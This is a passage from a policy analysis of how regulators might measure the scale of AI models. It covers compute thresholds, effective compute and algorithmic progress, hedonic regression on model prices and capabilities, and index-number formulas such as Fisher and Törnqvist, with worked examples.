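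Even less compute can sometimes raise test scores noticeably. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after further training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Tülu 405B is a version of Llama 3.1 405B from the research institute AllenAI. One stage of its training, on preferred answers, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the total, and raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

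Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models that they knew of. That reason has since weakened. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within about four to seven months. The growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's chips, but a count of pre-training alone would still miss a large part of the training compute.

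Adding reasoning training compute to the total does not solve the problem either, because a unit of it can improve a model much more than another unit of pre-training compute. A regulator could give it a higher weight, but the right weight probably depends on the base model, the reward model and how much reasoning training the model has already had. Epoch AI concludes that researchers understand these interactions too poorly to build a reliable combined measure.

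The usual total also excludes some of the compute behind a model's abilities. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts this compute if the data is private. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the EU exempts the compute used to train reward models.

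### Compute spent after training

A model can also do better by using more computation when it answers, known as inference-time compute. It can write out more steps, or produce many answers and choose the best. A single 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Fifty attempts of 20,000 tokens each would take a thousand times as much, with no change in training compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but required much more computation per answer. A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 that gained this much would perform like a conventional model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over three times the EU's threshold.

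Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude model use programming tools and outside sources of information. The model is a much better programmer with them, although its training compute is the same.

Erben and colleagues would leave inference-time compute out of the threshold because it depends on the companies and people who use the model. This is sensible for counting compute, since the developer can't know before release how many tokens each user will spend on a problem, and total use reflects a model's popularity more than its ability. DeepSeek-V3 would have to process about 44 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its pre-training did, and a popular but weak model could do the same. Still, the dangers depend on what someone can do with the finished system. In the EU, the Commission can consider a model's access to tools when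 deciding whether to designate it, but the American thresholds don't account for tool access.

### Are the replies to the critics convincing?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a broader case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, since small models often beat larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a small model when necessary, but this works only in the EU, and only if the Commission finds out about the model.

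Hooker objects that the rules don't account for low-precision arithmetic and new designs. Erben and colleagues reply that the hardware method gives consistent results regardless of either. This is too optimistic, because the choice between the 8-bit and 16-bit peak can double the estimate, as the DeepSeek-V3 example shows. Hooker also objects that compute doesn't measure data quality or better training methods, that nobody has scientifically justified the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ thresholds, and that fixed thresholds soon become outdated. Erben and colleagues largely accept these points and propose adjusting the threshold over time to capture the models trained with the most compute.

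The best argument for using training compute is that, as Epoch AI says, a regulator may only need to know which models to look at. Heim and Koessler argue that post-training improves all models without changing their ranking much, and that some techniques work best on models that already had a lot of pre-training. A small model might then match last year's leading models but not this year's. Epoch AI accepts much of this and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute.

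Compute is still a reasonable guide for finding the first model with a new dangerous ability. It is a much worse guide for finding every model with that ability, because later developers can reach the same level with less compute. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which fits the first purpose. The American definitions of catastrophic risk fit the second, because they refer to deaths and damage, which a model remains just as able to cause after a better one exists.

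### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers need less compute for the same result as they improve designs, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Effective compute tries to include it:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is how many times as much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP where the old one needed 10²⁵, the multiplier is 10, and a model trained with either method has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in terms of the old method.

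The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. If that pace had continued, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ in 2026. Gundlach and colleagues give good reasons to think that no single factor for each year would let a regulator adjust every model's compute for this progress.

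The researchers first measured improvements on small models, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but making the changes together gave only 7.9. Adding published estimates for data, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

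Most of the difference seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scales. The most important was replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text in order, with the Transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

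A short derivation shows why the gap widens. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *a* / *C*^*α* for the old design and *b* / *C*^*β* for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute that the old design needs gives

efficiency multiplier = constant × *C*^(*β*/*α* − 1)

where *C* is the new design's compute. If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If *β* is larger, it grows with compute.

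Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the change to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data, as the Chinchilla study recommended, contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, but Ho's estimate is still 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other innovations or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

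### Why there is no single conversion factor

The multiplier also depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but it stays at 2 compared with dense Transformers, so by that measure there is no progress. The models are the same in both comparisons, and only their training compute changes from year to year, which increases their advantage over LSTMs.

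Compute budgets are growing 4.1-fold a year, so the 63 per cent figure implies that the multiplier relative to LSTMs rises about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier would be about five times as high at the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as at the lower one of 10²³. A table of conversion factors would therefore need separate entries for each scale as well as each year.

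The choice of reference also changes the gap between two of the example models. If a mixture-of-experts design doubles efficiency, DeepSeek-V3 has an effective compute of 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to dense Transformers, and Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as much. Relative to LSTMs, Llama would have about 11 times as much. Llama ranks higher in both cases, but a rule that applied to any model within a factor of ten of the leader would cover DeepSeek-V3 only if the reference were dense Transformers.

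Even the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier studies. Tian and colleagues' formula, in which the advantage also increases with compute, gives DeepSeek-V3 a factor of 10.6 to 11.8. Its effective compute would then be 3.5 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as Llama's and well above the EU's threshold.

The evidence that efficiency depends on scale is limited. The experiments used tiny models, and the large factors come from extending the trends over several orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have put little such work into LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. The study also covers only innovations up to 2023 and did not test the effect of data. In a version revised in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer data sets could matter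 more, citing Patel and Han's September 2026 article "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If so, a multiplier would have to account for a model's training data, which developers rarely disclose.

Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. A regulator would have to choose a performance measure and a reference method, and could calculate effective compute only after training. If the measure is a benchmark score, any faults in the benchmark carry over to effective compute. But they think effective compute could eventually become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on an agreed basket of benchmarks.

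## What would a hedonic measure of model scale look like?

A hedonic measure of scale would combine a model's characteristics, such as its parameter counts and training tokens, into one number. The weight on each characteristic would come from a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a product contributes to its price or value. Economists have applied such regressions to cars and computers for decades and have recently begun to study the prices of language models. No published study seems to have built a hedonic measure of model scale for regulation.

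### From cars to computers

Hedonic regression began as a way to separate inflation from improvements in quality. If this year's cars cost 5 per cent more than last year's but have stronger engines, part of the increase pays for the engines. Pakes (2003) recounts in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* that Andrew Court introduced the method in 1939 and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961. Both estimated how car prices vary with characteristics and over time, then calculated how much the price of a car with unchanged characteristics had moved. In 1974 Sherwin Rosen supplied a theory of how the interaction of buyers and sellers in a market produces the link between price and characteristics.

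The most common form of the equation is log-linear, as Ramalho and Ramalho (2014), in *Convenient links for the estimation of hedonic price indexes*, explain:

log *p* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*

Here *p* is the price, the *x*'s are characteristics, and *u* is the residual, the part of the price that the characteristics do not explain. The regression finds the coefficients *β* that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. If a characteristic is also in logarithms, its coefficient is the approximate percentage change in price for a 1 per cent increase in that characteristic. With a coefficient of 0.5 on horsepower, a car with 10 per cent more horsepower costs about 5 per cent more.

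Economists turn this equation into a price index in two main ways. The time-dummy method pools all periods in one regression and adds a term *δ*ₜ for each period:

log *p*ᵢₜ = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ₖ*x*ₖᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

The coefficients stay the same throughout, and *δ*ₜ captures the price change that all products share. If it falls from 0 to −0.2, prices have dropped by 18 per cent at constant quality. The imputation method instead runs a separate regression for each period and uses both to predict the price of the same product:

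price index = predicted price in period 2 / predicted price in period 1

This works even for a product that has left the market, and it allows the value of each characteristic to change.

In the 1980s IBM and the US Commerce Department developed a hedonic price index for computers, which the department used in the national accounts. Studies of personal computers show how much the choice of method matters. In *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport report that between 1989 and 1992 average prices fell by about 11 per cent a year, while the prices of models that stayed on sale fell by about 20 per cent. The average fell more slowly because buyers were getting better machines.

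Pakes found that a hedonic price index for PCs fell by 15 to 19 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999, while an index of continuing models barely changed. About 85 per cent of PC models disappeared from the market each year, mostly because newer ones had made them obsolete, so the index of continuing models left out those that lost the most value.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began adjusting computer prices in a similar way in 1998, so the method has a record in official statistics. But Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices*, estimate that the BLS applies it to only about 7.5 per cent of the goods in the consumer price index. Traditional hedonic work is laborious because analysts need well-coded data on each product and must design a sensible regression for each type of good.

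### A candidate equation

For language models, the equation could be

log *y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log *A* + *β*₂ log *T* + *β*₃ log *D* + *β*₄ log *B* + *β*₅*K* + *u*

*A* is the number of active parameters, *T* the total number, *D* the number of training tokens and *B* the number of bits per parameter. *K* is 1 for a distilled model and 0 for any other. The left-hand side, *y*, is either the model's price or a measurement of its capability.

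The scale measure is the fitted value *y* that the equation predicts from a model's characteristics alone. A regulator would estimate and publish the coefficients, using a sample of existing models. A developer could then calculate a model's scale before training it, and anyone with the same inputs would get the same result.

Some simpler measures are special cases of this equation. If *β*₁ and *β*₃ are both 1 and the other slopes are 0, the fitted value is proportional to *A* × *D*, and therefore to training compute under the 6 × *N* × *D* rule. If only *β*₂ is nonzero, the equation ranks models by total parameters. A law that uses compute therefore sets these weights in advance, whereas a hedonic regression estimates them.

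The regression also gives an estimate of how much credit a mixture-of-experts model should get for its idle parameters. In a dense model, *A* and *T* are equal, so size contributes (*β*₁ + *β*₂) log *A*. Setting this equal to the contribution of a mixture-of-experts model's two counts, and solving for the size of the dense model, gives

equivalent dense size = *A* × (*T* / *A*)^*w*, where *w* = *β*₂ / (*β*₁ + *β*₂)

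The geometric mean belongs to this same family of formulas. The usable conversion methods give values of *w* for DeepSeek-V3 from 0.12 to 0.85, and a hedonic regression would estimate *w* from models that companies offer.

The legal definition would have to specify how to convert a fitted logarithm back into a price or score. Exponentiating the fitted value generally underestimates the average. Pakes multiplied by a correction based on the variance of the residuals, and without it the index numbers would have been about 20 per cent lower. The correction changes every reading by the same factor if the residuals vary equally for all models, but it can change the ranking if they vary more for some models than others, for example more for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones.

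### An example with invented data

The five models in this table and their prices and scores are invented. All five models use 16 bits per parameter, so the equation has no term for precision.

| Invented model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Distilled | Price per million tokens | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 25 billion | 25 billion | 1 trillion | No | $0.10 | 0.25 |
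| W | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | No | $0.40 | 0.50 |
| X | 25 billion | 400 billion | 1 trillion | No | $0.20 | 0.50 |
| Y | 25 billion | 25 billion | 16 trillion | No | $0.20 | 0.50 |
| Z | 25 billion | 25 billion | 1 trillion | Yes | $0.125 | 0.375 |

The last column measures capability by the ratio of right to wrong answers on a test, so 0.25 means the model got 20 per cent of the questions right. Researchers often use the logarithm of this ratio because, unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit.

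Comparing each model with V gives the coefficients for price. X has 16 times as many total parameters and costs twice as much, so *β*₂ is log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. W has four times as many parameters by either count and costs four times as much, so *β*₁ + *β*₂ = 1 and *β*₁ is 0.75. Y has 16 times as much training data and costs twice as much, so *β*₃ is 0.25. Distillation multiplies the price by 1.25.

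The same comparisons for capability give 0.25 for each of *β*₁, *β*₂ and *β*₃, and distillation multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.5.

The fitted price for DeepSeek-V3 is then

$0.10 × (37/25)^0.75 × (671/25)^0.25 × 14.8^0.25 ≈ $0.60

The readings for all three models in the running example are:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted price per million tokens | $3.22 | $0.60 | $0.26 |
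| Fitted right answers per wrong answer | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.75 |

These readings treat DeepSeek-V3 as undistilled, although DeepSeek transferred some reasoning skill into it from an R1 model. If that counts as distillation, DeepSeek-V3's capability reading rises by half, from 1.23 to 1.85. A yes-or-no indicator cannot distinguish this partial transfer from training on a teacher's outputs throughout.

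Estimated from the same five models, the credit for idle parameters, *w*, is 0.25 using prices and 0.5 using capability test results. DeepSeek-V3's equivalent dense size is therefore about 76 billion parameters if the regulator uses prices and 158 billion if it uses test results.

With five models and five coefficients, the equation fits perfectly, so we can't estimate its error. It is also very sensitive to individual prices. If the company selling X charged $0.40 instead of $0.20, *β*₂ would rise to 0.5 and DeepSeek-V3's fitted price to $1.24. If it charged $0.10, *β*₂ would be 0 and the fitted price would be $0.29. A larger sample would reduce this effect, but one company's pricing would still affect the measurement of another company's model.

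### Should the regression explain price or capability?

A price is not a direct measure of what buyers think a product is worth. Pakes starts from a simple model in which each firm sells one product and sets its price to maximise profit:

price = marginal cost + markup

A hedonic regression estimates the average of marginal cost plus markup for products with given characteristics. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The markup is the price divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent.

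The markup depends on what competitors sell. When a computer with a faster chip comes out, for example, the markup on the previously fastest computers falls, even though they are as fast as before. A regression coefficient therefore may not equal the value buyers put on a characteristic, and it can even be negative for a characteristic every buyer wants.

Suppose first that competition drives markups on language models to zero. Price then equals the cost of running the model, which depends mostly on active parameters and somewhat on the memory that total parameters take up. The developer has already paid for training data and distillation, so neither adds to the cost of the next answer. The fitted price would then roughly track the number of active parameters, and Llama's reading would be about eleven times DeepSeek-V3's. Developers use mixture-of-experts designs and distillation to get more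 capability at a lower running cost, so a measure based on price would give their models lower readings when these methods work.

Markups seem to differ widely. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage on Microsoft Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and found that open-source models were 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. They also estimated short-run price elasticities just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, the markup in Pakes's formula would be 91 per cent of the price. That is probably too high, since the estimates are preliminary and buyers have more time to switch in the long run, but it shows that price may be a poor guide to cost.

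Companies can also sell below cost, which Pakes notes may make sense if they learn from production or if early customers spread the word. A hedonic measure would then give a subsidised model a low reading, even though the subsidy doesn't change what the model can do.

Buyers also pay for things that do not concern a regulator. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, quotes Demirer and colleagues, who report that open-source models supply less than 30 per cent of the tokens people use, despite their much lower prices. They infer that the models differ in ways that intelligence scores do not measure. Some of those differences may matter for safety, but others, such as customer support and a familiar brand name, do not make a model more dangerous.

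If capability is the dependent variable, the fitted value is the capability that models of a given size, design and amount of data usually achieve, which is much closer to what AI laws are about. The regression then resembles the scaling laws for mixture-of-experts and distilled models, which predict loss from similar inputs. The studies behind those scaling laws trained mostly small models under controlled conditions. A hedonic regression could include far larger models, but their developers made many choices at once. A company that can afford a very large model can probably also afford better data and more experienced staff, and the regression would attribute part of the resulting gain in capability to size.

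A regulator concerned with dangerous abilities should therefore use capability, even though this brings in the problems of benchmark scores.

### What studies of language-model prices have found

The published work is about how fast prices fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, comes closest to the candidate measure. The study collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. It also estimated a capability score for 782 models from 4,605 benchmark results. For the 500 models with both a price and a score, the main equation is

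log price = constant + *β* × capability + month effect + residual

This equation uses capability as an explanatory variable, where the candidate measure uses parameters and tokens. Zhu re-estimated it over rolling 13-month periods. Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. An index that followed individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year, because most of the improvement came from new models that cost about the same as the ones they surpassed.

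Other studies look for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price per token, to account for models that charge little per token but use many tokens to reason. They then regressed the logarithm of this cost on performance and time. Their samples ranged from 21 prices for 19 models on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to 138 prices for 93 models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

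For models on the frontier of price and performance, the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. For all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The rate also depended on the level of performance, from 1.7-fold a year in the lowest group on GPQA Diamond to 31-fold in the highest. To separate technical progress from changing markups, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a threefold improvement per year remained.

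Epoch AI's estimate is higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of an OpenAI model that could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

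The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports a much slower decline. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year.

| Study | Period | Prices compared | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | All listed models with a capability score | 1.7-fold |
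| OECD | January 2024 to April 2026 | Quality-adjusted index of language models | About 2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to October 2025 | Frontier of price and performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |

The results differ partly because the price of a typical model is a poor indicator of the lowest price, and partly because the studies cover different periods and benchmarks. All four studies adjust for what models can do but not for how developers built them, so none provides coefficients for the candidate equation.

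Their results show how a threshold in dollars could fail. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a model's fitted price would drop from $1 to about 8 cents in a year, with no change in its abilities. A time term could remove this general decline, but the relationship between price and capability also changes. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in Zhu's first 13-month period, but 1.9 times as much in the last, which ended 17 months later.

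Even these figures depend on which benchmarks go into the capability score. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs that some models may have trained on the test questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between their scores. Without the six, one standard deviation of capability at the start raised the price only 1.3-fold instead of 3.5-fold. A regression with capability as the dependent variable would have the same problem, because its coefficients also depend on the distances between scores.

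### Missing data and correlated inputs

Fitting the candidate equation requires parameter counts and training data for many models, but the companies with the strongest models often publish neither. Outside researchers would have to estimate the coefficients mostly from open-weight models and apply them to closed ones. If closed models get more capability out of each parameter, their readings would be too low. A regulator could demand the missing figures in confidence, but then nobody else could reproduce the coefficients.

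The sample would also contain few models as large as the ones a law on frontier models has to classify. Those models are larger than almost everything in the data, so their measurements would be extrapolated. A new kind of design would be even harder to measure, because the regression would have no earlier examples of it.

Correlated inputs are a further problem. For dense models, the active and total counts are identical, so a regression on dense models alone can estimate only the sum of *β*₁ and *β*₂. In the invented example, the price coefficients were 0.75 and 0.25. Coefficients of 1.25 and −0.25, which have the same sum, would leave every dense model's fitted price unchanged but lower DeepSeek-V3's from $0.60 to $0.14. Telling which pair is right requires data on mixture-of-experts models. If those models all had about the same ratio of total to active parameters, the regression still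 could not separate the effect of that ratio from the effects of other features of mixture-of-experts designs.

Pakes ran into a milder version of this problem with personal computers. The regressions included both processor speed and its square, and the signs of the two coefficients reversed between years. Tests nearly always rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients had stayed constant, especially once machines with the Pentium II chip became common. Yet the price index hardly changed when Pakes added or removed characteristics. Expensive computers tended to be better in every respect, so errors in the separate coefficients mostly cancelled out.

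This reassurance does not apply to mixture-of-experts and distilled models. Their characteristics do not all rise and fall together, so their readings depend on the separate coefficients. These are the models for which a regulator needs a better measure than a parameter count.

A regulator could reduce the instability by fixing some coefficients in advance, such as by taking *w* from scaling-law experiments, but those experiments disagree. It could also estimate the coefficients once and write them into law. An unchanged model's measured scale would then stay stable, but the coefficients would become outdated as training methods improve. How to update them while keeping measurements comparable over time is a question for index-number theory.

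### Quality that the regression leaves out

Some improvements change none of the inputs in the candidate equation, so the fitted value would stay the same. For example, reasoning training greatly raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero but left its parameter count, precision and pre-training data unchanged. Adding post-training compute as an input would help, but data quality and training skill would remain in the residual, which the scale measure discards. A model that is unusually capable for its size would therefore get the same reading as an ordinary one with the same inputs.

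Economists have had the same difficulty with televisions. Erickson and Pakes (2010), in *An Experimental Component Index for the CPI*, used BLS data with an average of 234 televisions a month. Ten characteristics, such as screen size and whether the set had a flat screen, explained about 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of price but only about 2 per cent of the variation in price changes. The data showed whether a set had a feature, but not how good the feature was. Sets about to leave the market lost 2.7 per cent of their price over two months, compared with 1.5 per cent for all sets, probably because newer sets had better versions of the same features. An ordinary hedonic index did not capture this and fell at almost the same rate as an index of sets that stayed on sale.

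Their remedy uses the residual as evidence of the missing quality. Cafarella and colleagues set it out in two steps:

1. Regress the logarithm of last period's price on the characteristics, and keep the residual for each product.
2. Regress the change in the logarithm of price on the characteristics and that residual, and use the result to predict price changes, including those of products that have left the market.

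Two televisions with the same listed features can then have different predicted price changes if one had cost more. With this method, Erickson and Pakes found that standard hedonic indices had overstated inflation by more than 20 per cent. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a wide range of retail goods and consistently found larger quality adjustments than with other hedonic methods, including time dummies. The BLS reports that an expert panel has advised it to explore the approach.

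The remedy would help a regulator less because it requires an earlier price for the same product. For new products, Cafarella and colleagues set the earlier residual to zero. If a regulator did the same for a new model, the first measurement, which determines the duties that apply at release, would not account for any unusual quality.

A regulator could instead carry over the residual from the developer's previous model, assuming that a developer that did unusually well last time will do so again. Erickson and Pakes tested a similar assumption for televisions by treating each set's unobserved quality as having a constant effect on its price. This corrected only a small part of the bias, because the value of the unobserved features kept changing. The assumption is probably even weaker for language models, because it would have to hold from one model to the next, and a developer may completely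 change its data and training methods in between.

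## What does index-number theory require of a scale measure?

Index-number theory is the branch of economics that studies how to combine many prices or quantities into a single figure. Statistical offices use it to measure inflation. A regulator can use it to identify formulas that give contradictory results, such as ranking each of two models as smaller than the other, but not to decide how much weight to give each characteristic of a model.

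A simple index for the running example combines active parameters *A* and total parameters *T*, with weights that add up to one:

log *S* = *a* log *A* + (1 − *a*) log *T*

Here *S* is the scale reading and *a* is the weight on active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so its reading is 405 billion whatever the weight. DeepSeek-V3's reading falls from 671 billion when *a* is 0 to 37 billion when *a* is 1. The two models tie when

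*a* log 37 + (1 − *a*) log 671 = log 405

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = log (671/405) / log (671/37) ≈ 0.174

Llama therefore outranks DeepSeek-V3 only if active parameters carry more than about 17 per cent of the weight. This weight, *a*, equals one minus the credit that the conversion formulas give idle parameters, so the ranking reverses at a credit of 0.83, which is within the range for efficiency leverage.

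### Four formulas for one change in prices

The official reference on price indices is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), produced jointly by six international bodies. Diewert and Shimizu's *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025) draws heavily on the manual and gives a small example in which the main formulas disagree. In the example, a shop temporarily halves the price of one product, and customers stock up.

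| | Price before | Price during sale | Units sold before | Units sold during sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product on sale | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Other product | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The Laspeyres index takes the old basket of purchases and divides its cost at the new prices by its cost at the old ones:

(0.5 × 10 + 1 × 100) / (1 × 10 + 1 × 100) = 0.955

The Paasche index does the same with the new basket:

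(0.5 × 5,000 + 1 × 100) / (1 × 5,000 + 1 × 100) = 0.510

Prices have fallen by 4.5 per cent or by 49 per cent, depending on the basket. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two results, √(0.955 × 0.510), or 0.698. The Törnqvist index instead averages the products' price changes, by raising each price ratio to the power of the product's average share of spending in the two periods and multiplying the results. The product on sale made up 9 per cent of spending before the sale and 96 per cent during it, an average of 52.6 per cent, so the index is 0.5^0.526, or 0.694.

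Diewert and Shimizu regard the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes as equally plausible, which is a reason to average them with equal weight. They go through four ways of justifying a formula, and each leads to the Fisher index, the Törnqvist index or both.

### Prices, quantities and base periods for models

A scale measure corresponds to a quantity index, which uses prices as weights and compares quantities.

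| Price statistics | Scale of models |
|---|---|
| Quantity of each product | Amount of each characteristic, such as active parameters, total parameters or training tokens |
| Price of each product | Weight on each characteristic, in points per unit |
| Base period | Reference model |
| Current period | Model to be measured |
| Share of spending | Share of a model's points that comes from one characteristic |

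Suppose a regulator estimates new weights, perhaps by hedonic regression, whenever an important model comes out. With invented weights, a billion active parameters earn 3 points and a billion total parameters 1 point at Llama's release. At DeepSeek-V3's release the weights are the other way round. DeepSeek-V3's scale relative to Llama's is then:

- Laspeyres, with Llama's weights: (3 × 37 + 1 × 671) / (3 × 405 + 1 × 405) = 0.48
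- Paasche, with DeepSeek-V3's weights: (1 × 37 + 3 × 671) / (1 × 405 + 3 × 405) = 1.27
- Fisher: 0.78
- Törnqvist: 0.54

DeepSeek-V3 is either half as large as Llama or a quarter larger, depending on how size is measured. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes also give very different results here. Diewert and Shimizu expect these two indexes to agree closely only when prices and quantities change smoothly, and the differences between two models of different design are much less smooth than the changes between two ordinary months of shopping.

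The analogy is weakest for the index weights. Shops record the price of detergent, but idle parameters have no price of their own because nobody buys them separately. One of the main justifications for the Fisher index also assumes that buyers respond to known prices by choosing the cheapest basket that gives them a certain standard of living. That argument doesn't apply to a model's characteristics, which have no market prices.

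The economist Wolfgang Eichhorn proved that, with two or more products, total spending can't be split into a price level that depends only on prices and a quantity level that depends only on quantities. If every price is 1, total spending is the sum of the quantities, so the quantity level has to be proportional to that sum. By the same reasoning, the price level has to be proportional to the sum of the prices. But multiplying these two sums doesn't generally give a result proportional to total spending, which is the sum of each price times its quantity. This is why index numbers are ratios. For the same reason, a regulator whose weights change can't treat a model's points as its scale and has to compare the model with a reference model instead.

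### Tests that matter for a law

Economists judge index formulas by tests, properties that any sensible formula should have. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, a draft chapter of the manual, sets out twenty basic tests and several further ones. Five of them matter most for a legal trigger:

- Unit invariance: counting parameters in millions instead of billions does not change how models compare.
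- Monotonicity: more of any characteristic gives a higher reading.
- Identity: two models with the same characteristics get the same reading, even if the weights changed between their releases.
- Time reversal: exchanging the reference model and the measured model turns the result into its reciprocal.
- Circularity: comparing A with C through B gives the same answer as comparing them directly.

The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes both fail the time reversal test. With the invented weights and Llama as the reference, the Laspeyres index makes DeepSeek-V3 0.48 times as large as Llama. With DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, it makes Llama 0.79 times as large as DeepSeek-V3, so each model is smaller than the other. The Paasche index makes each larger than the other. According to Diewert, the Dutch economist Pierson was so upset in 1896 to find common formulas failing this test that he proposed giving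 up index numbers altogether.

Törnqvist passes time reversal but fails monotonicity, which could be worse in a law because a developer could get under a threshold by making a model bigger. Suppose the weights make active parameters 5 per cent of Llama's points and about half of DeepSeek-V3's. If DeepSeek raised the model's active parameters from 37 to 45 billion and kept the total the same, its reading would drop from 0.75 to 0.74 of Llama's. The extra active parameters would put more weight on the characteristic in which DeepSeek-V3 is furthest behind, and this would lower the reading by more than the parameters themselves raised it. Only rather extreme weights produce this result.

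Only the Fisher index passes all twenty of Diewert's basic tests, but it fails a further test, circularity, which requires that comparing two models through a third give the same result as comparing them directly. For example, we can add Gemma 3 27B to the comparison, with invented weights of 1 point for each kind of parameter at its release. The Fisher index makes DeepSeek-V3 15.8 times as large as Gemma and Llama 15 times as large. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore 1.05 times as large as Llama when compared through Gemma, but 0.78 times as large when compared directly. If a law covered every model at least as large as Llama, it would cover DeepSeek-V3 under the first comparison but not the second.

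### Which tests cannot hold together

No index formula can pass the positivity, time reversal, quantity reversal, price reversal and circularity tests all at once. Positivity means the index is always above zero. Quantity reversal means a price index stays the same when the two periods' quantities are swapped, and price reversal means a quantity index stays the same when their prices are swapped. Diewert shows that the only index that passes positivity and all three reversal tests is the Fisher index, which fails circularity.

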